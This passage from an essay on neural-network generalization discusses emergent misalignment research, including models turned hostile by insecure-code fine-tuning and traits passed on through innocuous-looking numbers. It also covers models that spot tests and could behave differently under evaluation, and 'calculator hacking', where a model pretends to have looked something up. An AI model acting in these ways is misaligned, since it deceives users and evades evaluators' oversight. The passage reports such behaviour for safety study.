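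Most people shown only those levels would probably go for the coin, but largely because they know from elsewhere that coins are valuable and that game designers put them there for players to collect. The levels themselves favour neither goal, and someone who had never come across money or video games might take the coin for a decoration on the finishing post. That person could still reach the end, notice that the game hadn't stopped and go back to try the coin, whereas the network had finished learning before the test began. A current language model's training text includes material about coins and games, so CoinRun is weak evidence about what such a model would learn from the same levels.

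### Insecure code and old bird names

Earlier human material can also lead a model to generalize much further than anyone intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on conversations in which the assistant answers requests for code with code that has security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o did so about 20 per cent of the time on a chosen set of questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and didn't appear after training on secure code.

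Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident, and that the experts they surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected. In another of their controls, the insecure code was nearly the same, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. The hostility largely disappeared. Since the code had hardly changed, the difference must have come from what the request implied about the assistant's intentions.

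In December 2025 Betley and colleagues described a stranger but less harmful case. They fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it gave the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used bird names to study the effect of diluting odd examples with harmless ones. Requests that began with "Michael" received an outdated bird name. Requests that began with "James" or "Alice" received a harmless one, such as the modern name of one of the same birds, or a name from John James Audubon's nineteenth-century bird book that is still in use. In general, the paper found that dilution can strengthen the effect of the odd examples. Perhaps the contrast makes their distinctive feature clearer, much as a child may learn more about "dax" from seeing some things that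 aren't daxes. If so, adding ordinary examples is not a reliable way to weaken the effect of bad ones.

### Characters already in the text

Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with other narrow lessons, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. A leading explanation is that models learn many characters, or personas, from human writing, and that fine-tuning strengthens one of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a direct test of this explanation. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that was common to four unrelated subjects and present before any fine-tuning. Removing it throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful lesson raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

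In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open models strengthened activity related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened activity related to safety and to being an assistant. Training on question-and-answer pairs reliably made models misaligned, but training on human-written documents with the same content did not do so reliably. This fits the explanation quite well, because the answers are the assistant's own words, while a document could be anyone's. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards.

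How far a trait spreads also follows a regular pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often models showed a trait in the area of their training, such as medicine, and in another area, such as sport. It converted each rate to a probit, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. For each pair of areas, the results from five models fell close to a single straight line. If the line were y = 0.8x − 1, a model that showed the trait in 50 per cent of its medical answers would show it in about 16 per cent of its answers about sport, and a model that showed it in 84 per cent of its medical answers would show it in about 42 per cent. A teacher who has measurements from a few models can therefore use the line to predict the spread in others, but the training examples alone aren't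 enough to draw it.

The effect is less clear-cut than these results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on good advice. Forty good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on bad advice didn't bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could make the model misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, so rates from different experiments aren't directly comparable. It also says the cause of the broad generalization is still contested.

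### A bad pupil or a good reader?

The hostility and the references to the telegraph are deviant ways to generalize from a lesson. A trainee who learned to write insecure code would be unlikely to become hostile to everyone, and an ornithologist who memorised Audubon's bird names wouldn't forget which century it was.

The networks' generalizations look quite human if we treat them as guesses about an author. A reader who found that a stranger had put a security hole in every program he wrote for someone, without warning them, would expect bad advice from him on other subjects too. The reader would think better of him if the other person had asked for flawed code to use in a course, and Betley and colleagues found the same difference in their control. A reader who found a letter full of outdated bird names would guess that it was old, and wouldn't be surprised if it also praised the telegraph.

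But a person can work out what sort of man wrote a letter without becoming like him. In pretraining, a model learns to continue other people's texts, and guessing the author well is useful only because it helps the model continue as that author would. Fine-tuning on the assistant's answers seems to use the same ability to change how the assistant responds. The persona experiments support this reading but don't prove it. If it is right, the network groups things much as we do but, unlike a human pupil, has no settled character of its own that the lesson leaves unchanged.

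This reading doesn't cover every case. Few readers would judge a stranger's character by the length of his answers, and one experiment has no obvious human parallel. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026) describes how researchers made a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They threw out every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. A person checking the remaining sequences would see only ordinary numbers, but training another model on them could still make it misaligned. According to *Subliminal Learning in AIs* (2025), traits pass on in this way only when both models come from the same base model, so the sequences can't contain a message that any good reader would find.

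## How much does agreement so far tell us about the next case?

The experiments that compare people with networks bear on an argument that deviant generalizations will be rare:

1. People who have had the same teaching seldom go on in deviant ways, because they share inductive biases.
2. Networks share many of these biases.
3. So networks will seldom go on in deviant ways.

The premise about people holds for arithmetic lessons, but only partly because people share biases. Children who extend a new name without correction agree much less closely than pupils in an arithmetic class. People in daily life agree more closely than those children do because they also correct one another for years. A network with exactly our biases but none of our corrections would therefore surprise us more often than other people do.

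The premise about networks is true of some networks and some biases. A few networks classify by shape as reliably as people do, and small networks begin with the same simple rules as people when researchers supply the features. But a single bias that we don't share can lead a network to a deviant rule wherever the examples leave a choice open. Suppose a lesson leaves ten such choices, and the network has a 95 per cent chance of making each one as its teacher would. If the choices are independent, the chance that it matches the teacher on all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. In the other 40 per cent of such lessons, it learns a rule that differs from the teacher's somewhere, though perhaps only in cases that never come up.

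So the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. A defender could argue for it more directly by saying that, whatever the network's biases, its answers have matched people's in thousands of tests, so they will probably match next time.

### Another finite series

The deviant pupil also had a perfect record up to 1000. Barman and colleagues argue that no finite test of a network can exclude a rule that departs from ours later on. Everything we have seen fits the description that a network goes on as people do, but it also fits the description that a network goes on as people do in every case that anyone tests before 2030 and differently in all the others.

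The description with the date in it resembles "grue", a kind of case Goodman addressed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he compared hypotheses that have some supporting evidence, no counterexamples, and some cases still to be checked. If two of these conflict, the one whose predicates people have used more in past predictions overrides the other. He called this history of use entrenchment. "Green" has figured in countless predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so we predict green grass. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, points out that the class of green things becomes entrenched, not the English word, so predictions about what is "vert" or "grün" count too. Goodman wanted to describe which inductions people accept, and he thought bringing our rules into line with accepted practice was all the justification anyone could have.

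By this standard, "goes on as people do" is clearly preferable to its rival with the date. But entrenchment gives less support to predictions about networks. Teachers have long predicted from one page of sums how a pupil will do on the next, but those pupils were human. Goodman also excludes any hypothesis that has a counterexample. "Whoever adds 15-digit numbers well adds slightly longer ones nearly as well" has held up for people, but Llama-3.2-1B's failure on longer sums showed that it is false if "whoever" includes networks.

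Dorst argues that Goodman's answer also runs into Kripke's problem. To count past predictions about green things, we have to know that earlier speakers meant green and not grue, and their finite use of the word fits both. Buckner raises a different doubt in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Our predicates may have become entrenched by historical accident, and the faint patterns that networks react to could be a different starting point for science. A network that uses unentrenched predicates may therefore predict very well, but it won't always generalize to new cases as we would.

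A defender can reply that the same doubts apply to people. No teacher has tested a pupil on every number, yet we trust pupils. This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but it doesn't yet give us a probability. Suppose the teacher thinks it 99 times as likely that the pupil will always add 2 as that he will do so up to 1000 and then change. Five hundred right answers below 1000 don't change those odds, because they count only against learners who would have gone wrong in that range. So the teacher's confidence about 1002 must rest on something besides the pupil's record.

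### What could replace a common upbringing?

When a human pupil has agreed with us so far, we have good reason to expect agreement on the next case. The pupil has human parents, a human body and several years of life among people, and teachers have watched millions of earlier pupils continue a number series past 1000 without trouble. For a network, the closest equivalent to earlier pupils is other training runs.

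Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training set, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, as in "(())", while every unacceptable string had neither property. A network could therefore learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. All 270 got at least 99 per cent of familiar strings right. The researchers then tried strings like "())(", which have equal numbers but bad nesting. Some networks accepted nearly all of these and others rejected nearly all of them, so networks trained on the same task had learned two different rules.

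A small third group accepted a new string whenever it began with an opening bracket. That rule would have misclassified half of the unacceptable training strings, so these networks can't have been using it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned this rule early in training, and that later training suppressed it only for strings of the familiar kind.

Networks can also diverge when they start from identical weights. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognition system six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed, a number that controls random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. On new recordings from the same collection, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On a different collection, they spanned 8.57 points,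 and the run with the lowest error rate on the first collection had the highest. Going through the same recordings three times did not reduce the differences in how errors were distributed across groups of speakers. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

A developer might train several networks and keep the one that does best on an unfamiliar test, but that network may not do as well on another test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that a small change to a picture won't alter a network's label. For handwritten digits, the networks that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For the Mars Frost dataset the correlation was weak, so a good result on one test set could be luck.

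Developers can keep every example a network was trained on, so they know more about its training than any parent knows about a child's upbringing. They can check, for instance, whether it ever saw a four-digit number. But the six speech systems were trained on identical recordings, so even a complete record of the training examples would not have shown which system would do badly elsewhere. Such a record can show where the examples allow more than one way of generalizing, which helps developers decide what to test.

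Looking inside the network may help more. Li and colleagues examined how much weight each part of a network gave to each bracket in familiar strings. In some networks, one part singled out the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. But when the researchers switched such parts off, they found that some had been working against the rule. So the pattern can help predict whether a network will apply the rule, even if it doesn't cause the network to do so.

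This is much like a teacher's knowledge of children. The teacher has no theory of the brain but has seen many pupils and knows what usually follows from what. However, the researchers needed a large population of networks to find the sign, and nobody trains the largest language models hundreds of times. A theory of the networks' bias could remove the need for a population, but the bracket results suggest that it won't be simple. A common technique for keeping weights small made more networks with one or three layers follow the counting rule, but made more networks with two layers follow the nesting rule. Someone who knew only that networks tend to learn simple rules could not have predicted that.

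### Rare among which cases?

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them of a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This is because, if the event has probability p, the chance of n cases without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) and falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3.

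Suppose a network has gone on as people would in 3,000 randomly chosen cases. The bound on its rate of deviation is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the rate is that high, the chance that 1,000 further independent decisions contain no deviation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

| Cases so far without a deviation | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of 1,000 more without one, if the rate equals the bound |
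|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 99% |

The true rate may be well below the bound, or even zero. But a clean record that seems long can still allow many deviations once people use the network heavily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a billion answers would include about a million deviations.

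The calculation also assumes that later cases come from the same set as the tests. A network might add 3,000 random pairs of numbers correctly, none longer than 15 digits, but get every sum with longer numbers wrong. If 2 per cent of its later sums have longer numbers, its error rate is at least 2 per cent, twenty times the bound. The chance of 1,000 correct sums in a row is then about one in 600 million. Another 30,000 tests with short numbers would lower the bound without reducing the errors.

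OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by testing new models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in use. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

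Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between their test set-up and the real service, and calculate that without these differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Users had not suddenly begun to ask different questions, so inputs can shift in ways that nobody thinks of as part of the question. The forecasts also hold only for traffic like the sample, and new tools or new uses could change that traffic.

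The cases checked so far can differ from the next one because they were tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use, it recognised at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each group of conventional tests, and mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. A model that can tell them apart could learn to respond one way in tests and another way elsewhere, and we could not detect this from its test results. The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones, which is a good reason to prefer them.

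Random sampling is also a poor way to find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of turning up in a sample of one million. Testers therefore often search for failures deliberately, but then the failure rate in their tests is no longer an estimate of how often failures normally occur. For instance, an attacker can compute an adversarial example that random noise would hardly ever produce.

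Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a way to search for prompts that produce bad answers and still estimate how probable such prompts are. Their program draws random prompts, keeps the fraction that produce the worst answers, makes new prompts close to those, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth each time, three rounds reach prompts with a combined probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. They used this to measure how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers. But the program builds its prompts from another language model's vocabulary, and the probabilities changed considerably when the researchers used a different model's vocabulary. They warn against treating these probabilities as rates in ordinary use.

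Jones and colleagues get more out of a clean record by estimating the probability that each query will produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't yet done so. The chance of at least one bad answer to n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for the separate queries. Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high values, and the researchers found that the highest values grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. From 900 queries they could forecast the worst of 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse. The method needs some trace of the bad behaviour in the test queries, and it assumes that later queries are of the same kind. The deviant pupil leaves no trace. Below 1000 he isn't even slightly inclined to add 4.

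Independence matters too. If 1,000 clerks each get 0.1 per cent of questions wrong, for unrelated reasons, a question put to all of them will produce about one wrong answer, which can be detected by comparing it with the other 999. A thousand identical copies of a network that always answers the same way will all be right or all be wrong. At the same error rate, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that every copy is right, compared with 37 per cent for the clerks, but a 0.1 per cent chance that every copy is wrong and comparing their answers reveals nothing. Similar test questions cause the same difficulty. If 3,000 sums belong to only 30 types, and the network gets either all or none of each type right, the record amounts to 30 cases and the upper bound on the network's error rate rises to about 10 per cent.

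### When would anyone notice?

A deviation rate of 0.1 per cent may be excellent for a network that translates menus but terrible for one that calculates doses of medicine. The total harm depends on how much harm each deviation does and how many occur before someone corrects the network.

Wittgenstein's pupil makes a mistake that does little harm and is easy to catch, since his teacher knows the right answer and sees the page within minutes. People often use a neural network because they don't know the answer or don't have time to work it out, so its mistakes can be harder to catch. A wrong sum in a shop may be found the same day, when the till doesn't balance, but a slightly odd way of ranking job applicants might go unnoticed for years, since nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

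Calculator hacking is also hard to notice because the sum may well be right, which leaves the user with nothing to complain about. Williams and colleagues detected such behaviour with a grader that could read the model's reasoning, which users and outside researchers normally can't see in full. They also put the limit of what their audit could detect at about 3 cases in 100,000. A new kind of misbehaviour just below that limit could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

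Heavy use can bring a deviation to light sooner. If a network deviates in 0.1 per cent of its decisions, and someone notices one deviation in fifty, it will make 50,000 decisions on average before anyone notices one. A clerk who made 100 decisions a day would take 500 days to make that many, while a network that made a million a day would take a little over an hour. This helps only if someone reports the deviation to a person who can act on it. The developer can then correct every copy at once, which a school cannot do with its pupils.

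But the network also has to generalize from a correction, which contains a finite number of examples. Some models became hostile after training on insecure code, which shows how far the effects of narrow training can spread. Even harmless retraining may produce a somewhat different network. Ginjala and colleagues trained their system six times, and for the group of speakers it served worst, the error rates of the six runs covered 4.68 percentage points. Testing a single run gave a 95 per cent interval only 1.76 points wide, because the interval allowed for the choice of test recordings but not for training the system again. The 3/n bound does not allow for retraining either, so after a correction the developer should start counting again from zero.
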